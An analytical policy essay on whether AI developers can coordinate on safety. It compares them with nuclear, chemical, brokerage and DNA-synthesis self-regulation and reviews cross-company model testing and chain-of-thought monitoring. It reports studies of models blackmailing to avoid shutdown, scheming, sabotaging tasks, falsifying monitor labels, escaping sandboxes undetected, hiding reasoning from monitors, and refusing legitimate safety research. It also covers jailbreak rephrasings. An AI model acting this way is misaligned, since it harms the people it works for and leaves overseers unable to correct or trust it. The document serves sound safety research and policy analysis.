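The first commitment is consistent with the result in *Racing to the Precipice* that a team with a clear lead can be safe without losing the race. The second resembles the strategy that sustains cooperation in the repeated game, where each company is careful as long as the others are. Conditional promises like these can be more credible than an unconditional promise to stop, because a company has less reason to abandon them. They also reward competitors for becoming safer, whereas OpenAI's clause allows a response only when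 another developer becomes less safe.

But neither of the first two commitments covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell whether one is. That is the most dangerous case in both models and probably the most likely in practice. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, as an April 2026 revision made explicit, but it has not promised to pause.

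The promises to delay also apply only to highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly with a lot of help from automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if the overall rate of progress stays constant, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The commitments may therefore not apply until a race is well advanced and the temptation to cheat is strong.

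*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, reports that many outsiders consider the rewrite a broken commitment and ask why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it announced the change openly, but it dropped its most demanding promise before that promise had forced it to stop. A competitor deciding whether to rely on a new agreement would be sensible to consider this.

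### Delays that a company accepted alone

OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack is better evidence of willingness to make sacrifices, because the company stopped some of its work. The general pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also expanded its automated monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest reinforcement learning run resumed on 28 August, less than six weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

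OpenAI accepted these costs without any promise from its competitors, which the simple game would not predict. But the attack had given OpenAI strong reasons of its own to fix its security, and OpenAI did not have to trust a competitor to stop too.

The companies have not yet agreed on a joint limit. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that they did not specify where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it. Until the companies settle both questions, they will have no clear way to tell whether one of them has cheated.

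## How self-policing has worked in other industries

Other industries have faced the same problem, some for decades. American nuclear plants, chemical companies, stockbrokers and makers of synthetic DNA have set up private bodies to hold members to common rules. These bodies differ most in who inspects a member and what the member loses if it fails the inspection.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission recommended stricter government standards and told the industry to police standards of its own as well. That December the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

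At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the plant and another week or two on the report. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how the plant dealt with its mistakes. INPO paid industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

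INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. The public never saw the grades, but once a year INPO's president showed them all to the 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

The plants' mutual insurer did see them, and charged better plants less. It also required any company that left INPO to prove that it had equivalent oversight, which no company had ever tried to do. Devanney, a blogger who strongly prefers INPO to the government regulator, adds that federal liability law requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. This gave each company a direct financial interest in the safety of even the worst-run plant in the country.

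INPO had no legal power over its members, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, did. The threat of NRC action worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but slowly. From December 1984 INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, and its concerns led the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the inspectors began reporting problems.

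The industry's safety record improved greatly. Plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the oil spill commission reports that collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed history of the change, presents it as a surprising success for self-regulation. INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine because every plant was a member and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 1991 review by Congress's audit office, found that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. In *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary*, it also opposes replacing government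 inspections with industry self-assessments.

INPO now sends smaller teams to sites that perform well, but still gives grades. Its rules on sharing incidents are especially relevant to AI. According to NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), part of which INPO wrote, a plant must send a preliminary report on the most urgent events within six working days of discovering them. INPO looks for lessons in these reports and sends recommendations to every plant. The two most serious classes of recommendation are mandatory, and inspectors check that each plant has acted on them. If AI developers had followed a similar rule, and OpenAI had treated its agents' message board as urgent in late May, competitors would have known about it by early June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

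INPO's inspections would be harder for AI developers to copy. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the chemical industry, draws on Rees to explain why INPO had an easier job. It had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". AI also has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training runs would learn things of great commercial value, whereas a utility can't win another's customers by learning how it maintains its pumps. The oil spill commission saw a similar difficulty in offshore drilling, where methods vary and companies guard them. Nuclear inspectors also work with a small number of well-understood designs, while nobody yet has an equally settled idea of what a well-run AI training programme looks like.

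### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a set of common safety and environmental codes, and the American trade association adopted it in 1989. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the companies had a shared problem.

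Every member of the association had to adopt the codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to organise certain activities but set no standards for the results. For example, one required companies to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress and sent in the result with its chief executive's signature. No outsider had to check it, and in its first decade the association expelled nobody for breaking the codes. The Seoul commitments on AI have a similar weakness, since each developer sets its own risk thresholds.

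King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner faster than other companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database to which American factories must report their emissions. The sample had 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox measured each company's performance in three steps:

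1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of accidental spill that a company must report. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
2. For every year and every narrow branch of the industry, they estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit. A facility's score was the gap between its actual emissions and this estimate.
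3. They averaged the scores of each company's facilities, with more weight on the larger ones, and followed the change from year to year.

Companies that polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 members improved no faster than they had before, while non-members began to improve faster.

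The evidence that membership made companies worse is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect. But this test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, or have already made the cheapest improvements. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a different method and found a larger harmful effect. It compared 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants.

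The results for accidents are much better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, they also found a reduction, but of only 0.66. The larger estimate depends on the questionable assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution pushed companies to join but did not itself make their plants safer. One plausible reason for the better results is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, AI developers will cooperate more readily on failures that hurt them, such as a model attacking its own developer's systems, than on failures that mostly hurt other people.

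In 2005, the association made outside certification mandatory. Andrew King thought this had helped, citing early evidence in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But a later study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

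The content of the audits may explain this. The American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance* describes auditors who read a company's policies and records, interview staff and check that the company follows its own rules. An accreditation body monitors the auditors, so they are independent, but they mostly check that a management system exists and works as written. A plant could pass and still pollute more than its neighbours. SAFA plans to accredit auditors of AI models and laboratories, and its audits could fail in the same way if they examined a developer's procedures but not its models' behaviour.

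The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, says its members are three times safer than other chemical companies, according to the regulatory news service 3E. That comparison alone can't show that the programme caused the difference, because large companies with good safety departments may be more likely to join.

Nobody could yet repeat King and Lenox's study for AI, because no database comparable to theirs records how often each developer's models misbehave. They had ten years of public emissions figures for both members and non-members, which the law required companies to report. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries.

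### Stockbrokers

Demis Hassabis named FINRA as the model for an AI standards body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering something similar. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, but its power comes from federal law. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended in 1938, allows an association of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator. The association must then enforce securities law and its own rules against its members.

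Nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public has to belong to FINRA. If its examiners find that a firm has cheated customers, FINRA can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. A firm that is expelled or quits in protest generally can't go on dealing with the public. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA and can penalise it for failing to enforce them.

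Even with these powers, FINRA has missed major frauds. Examiners from FINRA and its predecessor visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his Ponzi scheme. A review FINRA's board ordered in 2009 found that they had also failed to act properly on repeated warnings about Allen Stanford, who was selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. Critics say such failures are to be expected when an industry funds its own regulator. But the SEC also received detailed warnings about Madoff and missed the fraud, so industry funding can't have been the only cause.

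Others object that a private body has too much power. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If Congress gave an AI standards body the power to shut a developer out of the market, a government agency would probably have to oversee that body.

In finance, the SEC set up a voluntary programme in 2004 that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had badly underestimated their exposure to a fall in house prices. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace …*, concludes from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight.

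SAFA's founders have so far copied FINRA's structure without its legal backing. They would also have trouble reproducing its finances, because FINRA can expel one of its more than 3,000 member firms without much effect on its budget, while a body with three main backers can't. FINRA enforces rules that legislators and courts have developed over 90 years, whereas AI developers still disagree about what evidence would show that a model is safe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) argues that such design choices will determine whether a FINRA-style regulator for AI can work.

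### DNA synthesis

Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, which drew attention to the risk that somebody could assemble a dangerous pathogen from mail-order DNA. Three years later five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Together they made 80% of the world's synthesised genes, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN.

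Under a common protocol, members of the gene synthesis consortium check the customer and compare the full sequence of every order with a database of regulated pathogens, as ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* explains. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) reports that the consortium had grown to 23 members. Suppliers had to show they could screen orders before joining, but the consortium did not require another test afterwards, so a member's screening could deteriorate without anyone in the consortium finding out.

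There is little evidence of how well the screening works. Nobody knows how many attacks it has prevented, and until recently the suppliers had no common way to measure its accuracy. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a prototype test set that a consortium working group built. Four developers of screening software ran sequences from three groups of controlled organisms through their tools, partly to establish a baseline for accuracy. Even experts found some sequences hard to classify, because definitions of risk are ambiguous.

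The more obvious weakness is that suppliers can stay out. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes that the consortium still represents most of the world's capacity and that screening is voluntary. If its members made 80% of all synthetic genes and screened perfectly, they would still remove less than 80% of the danger, because a determined attacker would look for a supplier that doesn't screen. That supplier could also charge less, because it avoids the cost of screening.

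The US government came close to solving this problem. It issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, and a presidential order then made screening a condition of federal research funding. This condition would have put pressure on non-members through their customers. But another presidential order reversed it in mid-2025 and left the policy uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

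A small group of AI developers would have the same difficulty with misuse as the DNA suppliers, because malicious users could go to developers outside the group. But users don't seek out models that will break out of their sandboxes, so a partial agreement is more useful against unintended behaviour than the DNA example suggests. The DNA suppliers do have an easier technical task, because they can compare an order with a list of known pathogens, while AI developers have no list of everything a model might do wrong.

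### What AI developers had by late 2026

| | Inspection | Sanction | Compulsory membership | Public regulator | Shared exposure to one member's accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **INPO** | Regular visits by expert peers | Poor grades before other chief executives, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | Not by law, but insurance makes it hard to leave | The NRC, which can close a plant | Strong: insurance, liability and reputation |
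| **Responsible Care** | Self-assessment at first, mandatory outside audits from 2005 | Expulsion from the trade association, which it had not used by 2000 | Only for members of the association | Environmental and safety agencies, which do not enforce the codes | Mainly reputation |
| **FINRA** | Examinations by its own staff | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Yes, for nearly all firms that deal with the public | The SEC, which also supervises FINRA | Some, through investors' confidence |
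| **Gene synthesis consortium** | A test on joining, with no required retest | No legal penalty | No | No general US requirement to screen | Mainly reputation |

METR's voluntary review of four AI developers and the outside audits promised in the White House accord were a start toward inspection, but neither provided for visits as regular and thorough as INPO's.

They had no joint sanction, and membership was voluntary. SAFA might eventually provide a sanction if large customers came to require its approval. Some people in the industry are sceptical. 李 cites someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new institution to respond to public worry without solving the problem. The oil spill commission had a related concern about drilling, and insisted that any safety body for oil companies be separate from the American Petroleum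 Institute because the institute also lobbied against stricter rules.

Public regulation was patchy. The European Commission could fine developers, but no US agency could withdraw a company's permission to train frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor. The White House had also told the companies to agree on standards before the government went further, which risked letting voluntary standards take the place of regulation. American power companies once avoided Environmental Protection Agency regulation of toxic coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

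AI developers most resembled the nuclear industry in their shared exposure to accidents, though only in part. One company's accident can bring suspicion on the others, and the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. But developers had no mutual insurance, and one might gain customers from a competitor's accident. Mutual insurance is one part of the nuclear model that companies could copy without waiting for Congress. If the leading developers insured one another against damage by their models, each would lose money when another was careless, and would have a reason to demand inspections good enough to set the premiums. In the repeated game, this would reduce the payoff from racing and help competitors discover it sooner.

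## Do shared training and testing practices reduce unintended behaviour?

An industry body can make its members follow a practice, but their models will behave better only if the practice works. For example, later studies of the chemical industry's outside audits found no clear effect on pollution or accidents. AI developers have more useful practices to share than management procedures. There is fair evidence for some of these individually, but almost none about what happens when several companies adopt them together.

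### What companies could share

Suppose training leaves 100 faults in a model and the developer's tests find 80 of them. The other 20 remain when people start using the model. A developer can reduce that number by creating fewer faults or by finding more of them, and companies could help one another with both.

- **Training rules** reduce the number of faults that arise. One simple rule is to remove tasks that have no honest solution, because a model can earn a reward on them only by cheating. A less obvious method is inoculation prompting, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described in October 2025. Researchers trained a model on examples of cheating in software tests, with prompts that asked for the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. The likely reason is that it learned to follow an unusual instruction rather than a general habit.
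- **Test suites** find more of the faults that training leaves behind. Anthropic has released two tools that any developer can use. Petri has AI agents build test scenarios for other models, and Bloom generates tests for whatever behaviour a researcher specifies. A competitor can run both on an unreleased model without showing the model to anyone.
- **Methods for finding hidden faults** help when testers don't know what to look for. AuditBench is a collection of 56 language models in which researchers deliberately implanted hidden behaviours. A developer can try an auditing method on them and see what it misses. That is impossible with an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of its faults.
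- **Reports of failures** do some of both. A company that learns of a competitor's defective training task can remove similar tasks of its own, and it can add a test for the behaviour that the task produced.

Some training and testing practices are much easier to share than others. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. A fixed test is mostly a set of prompts and a scoring method, so a competitor can run it without learning much about OpenAI's models. Results from monitoring during training, however, could reveal a lot about how the company trains its models.

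### The cross-tests of 2025

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal tests on each other's released models, and both published the results on 27 August. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, the aim was to find blind spots in each company's own testing.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface for software developers. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore describe what the models tended to do in deliberately difficult situations, and don't measure how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

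OpenAI tested for scheming, or deceptive pursuit of a goal, in 13 simulated settings designed with the evaluator Apollo Research. In one, an agent gets an impossible programming task and can claim to have finished it. In another, the agent promises a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, then finds that the tool would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each setting 100 times, counted how often the model schemed and averaged the rates.

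Anthropic relied more on automated exploration. A summary of its write-up, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes Claude-based agents that generated thousands of simulated interactions with the models under test. Another agent investigated each model in 50 open-ended sessions of about 100 turns. Researchers also built fictional scenarios by hand, including the blackmail tests. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* gives figures for those tests.

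| Behaviour | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall; there was almost no difference between the two companies |
| Blackmail to avoid being shut down | Anthropic | Every model sometimes tried it when given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive: o3 in 9% of samples, o4-mini in 1% |
| Secret sabotage of a task | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they were better agents; o4-mini did well for its ability |
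| Flattery and agreement with delusions | Anthropic | All the models showed some; validation of delusions was most frequent in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |
| Help with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models |
| Invented facts, without web access | OpenAI | Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and invented more |
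| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini scored somewhat better than the Claude models, but grading errors explained most of the gap on one major test |

OpenAI's list of lessons includes no serious fault in its own models that its tests had missed. Anthropic's results mostly confirmed what OpenAI had already found or was working on. OpenAI did value the scenarios that its own tests had not emphasised, such as whistleblowing and conversations about spirituality.

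The tests of Claude produced more specific findings. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguised versions. Both Claude models were most vulnerable when a harmful request was rephrased as a question about the past, which o3 resisted better. Both also answered a few harmful questions that weren't disguised. Some of this may have been new to Anthropic, but OpenAI couldn't know what Anthropic had already found.

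The exercise was a poor way to rank the companies. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known tendencies. Anthropic's testing software was poorly suited to OpenAI's reasoning models, and OpenAI's automated grader often marked Claude's more nuanced refusals as failures. But these problems also support cross-testing, because a company that builds its tests from its own models' past failures is likely to miss other kinds of failure, and a competitor's tests can catch some of them.

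A more serious limit is that both companies tested finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. To catch it, companies would have to test each other's prototypes, and few will want to show a competitor their next product. The arrangement also depends on goodwill, since either company can decline to take part again.

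Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have repeated the exchange in 2026. The nearest equivalent is a set of simulations in which Anthropic (2026) tested at least 14 models from six developers, including Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anthropic published cases of models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels for AI monitoring. The tests were useful, but the other developers did not test Claude in return.

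A government body can test several companies' models without showing any of them a competitor's model. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether three Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants at an AI company. They found no sabotage, but two of the Claude models frequently refused certain safety research tasks. Such refusals are also unintended behaviour, and could hinder a company that relies on models for alignment work.

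### Keeping the chain of thought readable

The best-known proposal for a common training practice concerns the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should keep it useful for monitoring. The 41 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, writing in a personal capacity. Models that cheat often write down their plan first, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". An automated monitor can read this and block the action or alert a person.

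Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. When a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for a long sum. If a dangerous plan requires that much reasoning, part of the plan should appear in the text. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and monitoring is less reliable there because that tendency can disappear.

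Training can make the chain of thought misleading. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the model's reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing down the plan. If cheating still gets a high score, training may reinforce cheating without a written plan. The developer then gets fewer warnings and may wrongly conclude that the model has improved.

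Developers can also cause this damage by accident. A penalty for long reasoning may teach a model to skip important steps. Rewards for answers that look good can affect the reasoning too, because mostly the same weights produce both. Even fixing the faulty tasks that a monitor uncovers creates some pressure over several training runs, because only the cheating that the monitor missed survives. Larger-scale reinforcement learning might also make the reasoning drift away from ordinary English, and a new kind of model might reason without writing anything down.

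Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to agree on standard measures of how well a monitor can use a model's chain of thought, publish the scores with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train or release. They did not propose an absolute ban on training the chain of thought. If readability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model, or accept a small loss in exchange for a large improvement in alignment. This flexibility is sensible because nobody knows how much training pressure is safe, but it also makes the recommendation hard to enforce.

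Companies have adopted monitoring more clearly than restraint in training. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier model to review another's actions and reasoning. But the companies have no joint rule to protect the chain of thought. Such a rule is not among the four layers of control in the White House accord or in the published outlines of SAFA. Individual companies may follow the advice, but outsiders can't easily tell while training methods stay private. In AISI's sabotage tests, Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not GPT-5's.

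Readable English is not enough to make deception easy to detect, as the cross-tests had already suggested. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, although some of its reasoning was close to gibberish, scattered with words like "illusions" and "overshadow". Opus 4 wrote more naturally but often avoided words associated with deception while it deceived. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports newer research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main evidence of bad behaviour.

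The evidence from 2026 is mostly discouraging. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that let AISI's testers monitor frontier models, and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. The following figures from their work come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026):

- Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.
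- Recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do it in real use.
- In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it made an attempt. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

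Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. It could see the model's actions but not its reasoning, so the result gives some idea of how much protection would remain if the chain of thought stopped being useful.

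The mathematics result is a bigger problem for the 2025 proposal. A rule against certain kinds of training can preserve a model's habit of writing out its reasoning, but it can't make a model rely on written reasoning again once the model can work without it. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

Developers might be able to deliberately restore some of the monitorability that models lose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that made models easier to monitor, including models whose reasoning had already become less useful. The paper distinguishes reasoning that omits the relevant information, reasoning that contains it in a form nobody can understand, and clear reasoning that the monitor misjudges. Missing information is the hardest problem, because even a perfect monitor can't use what isn't there. Researchers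 don't yet know how well the gains hold up after further training, or against a model that tries to evade the monitor.

An agreement on training would probably add most if it covered models that reason without text. If these models turn out to be cheaper or more capable, a company that is alone in avoiding them will fall behind. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI should not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. A developer would find it easier to accept that restriction if its competitors accepted it too.

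### Common methods and common blind spots

The main objection to shared practices is that companies that train and test their models in the same way may all miss the same faults. Suppose a model has 100 faults and its developer finds 80. A competitor's tests also find 80% of faults. If the two sets of tests fail independently, the competitor finds 16 of the other 20, leaving four. If their failures partly overlap, so that the competitor misses 60% of what the developer missed, 12 remain. If the tests are identical, all 20 remain.

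Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one leaderboard they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. The correlation was higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so errors may become more alike as models improve.

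*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a measure that also takes account of correct answers and of how confident each model is. It compares the agreement between two models with the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A simplified version of the similarity score ignores confidence. It is 0 when two models agree no more often than their accuracy implies, and 1 when they always agree. Suppose each model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and they would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity score is 0.28.

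The researchers also had language models grade other models' answers. One of Google's open models, for example, graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. The judges tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. This bias matters for the cross-tests, because Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results. It matters even more for monitoring, where a company may use one of its models to watch another. Swapping monitors with a competitor could help, but the benefit is limited because accurate models from different developers also tend to make similar mistakes.

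Both studies mostly measured errors on factual and reasoning questions, which may be a poor guide to unintended behaviour. OpenAI has limited but more direct evidence from tests in which it told models to act as mathematics tutors who never give away the answer, then tried to talk them out of it. One calm request, from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the teaching, fooled all but one of the models. But of the two best performers, o3 was more likely to give in to appeals to authority or sympathy, and Sonnet 4 to claims that the rules had changed. Anthropic also found distinct priorities when it asked models from four developers more than 300,000 questions about conflicting values. Models from different companies therefore still vary enough for that variety to be worth preserving.

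Shared tests threaten that variety much less than shared training methods do. A company can run a competitor's tests alongside its own, so a bad test wastes some effort but needn't displace a good one. But each model has only one training history, and if every company replaces its own method with a common one, a flaw in that method affects every model. A method that taught models to conceal cheating would be especially harmful, because the common tests might then show an improvement across the industry.

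Shared tests become dangerous when developers only have to pass one suite. Companies then have a reason to drop their other tests and train their models until the models pass it. A standards body such as SAFA could reduce this risk by changing its tests regularly, keeping some secret, and requiring each developer to run tests of its own.

It is safer for companies to agree on which training practices to prohibit than to all adopt the same training method. A rule against rewarding models for tasks that have no honest solution removes a known source of cheating and leaves companies free to differ in everything else. A rule against penalising incriminating reasoning has similar advantages, though it could rule out a useful alignment method, as Korbak and colleagues recognised. It would be better for only some companies to try newer methods, such as training models to be easier to monitor, at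 least until there is evidence that the benefits last.

### The case for sharing research privately

Publication is the better way to share most safety research, because anyone can then check it and small developers can use it. But a test is less useful once its questions appear in training data. A detailed account of how a model escaped from a sandbox could help an attacker, and an account of a faulty training task could reveal how a company trains its models. A company's lawyers might allow it to share such material with five competitors under a confidentiality agreement, but not to publish it.

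The Frontier Model Forum already has the legal and technical arrangements for sharing information, and its members have used them against a direct threat to their business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on their models' outputs. They can evidently exchange sensitive information when they have a strong reason to. It is less clear whether they would be as willing to tell one another about embarrassing failures in their own training.

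Private research also gets less criticism. If Anthropic had shared only its July explanation of its break-ins, and only with competitors, those competitors might have fixed their test environments and paid too little attention to their models' reasoning. A reasonable compromise is to do what security researchers do with software flaws, which is to tell the affected companies first and publish once they have had time to fix the problem. Test questions that must stay secret could go to an independent body, so that at least somebody outside the industry could judge whether they were any good.

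### The missing measurement

No study has measured whether coordination lowered the rate of unintended behaviour. The existing experiments test individual practices. Anthropic's experiment with 80 gameable tasks, for instance, is good evidence that faulty tasks can make a model behave worse. It doesn't show that an agreement between companies would lead them to remove more faulty tasks than they otherwise would.

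The cross-tests cannot settle the question either. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, launched after the testing, was substantially better on sycophancy and misuse, but the company had already been working on both. There are also many questions about the science of safety testing and the independence of outside evaluators, as Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

A proper study would need an independent body to run the same undisclosed tests on every developer's models over several years. The companies would adopt a shared practice at different times, preferably in random order, so that researchers could compare adopters with non-adopters. With only about six leading developers, and new models every few months, the results would still be uncertain, especially if the models could distinguish the tests from ordinary use. A quicker option is for each company to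 train two small models, one with the practice and one without, and pool the results. A standards body could then check whether a practice that worked at one company also worked at the others before requiring it of everyone, although this would not measure the effect of an agreement.

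## Human oversight of how models are used

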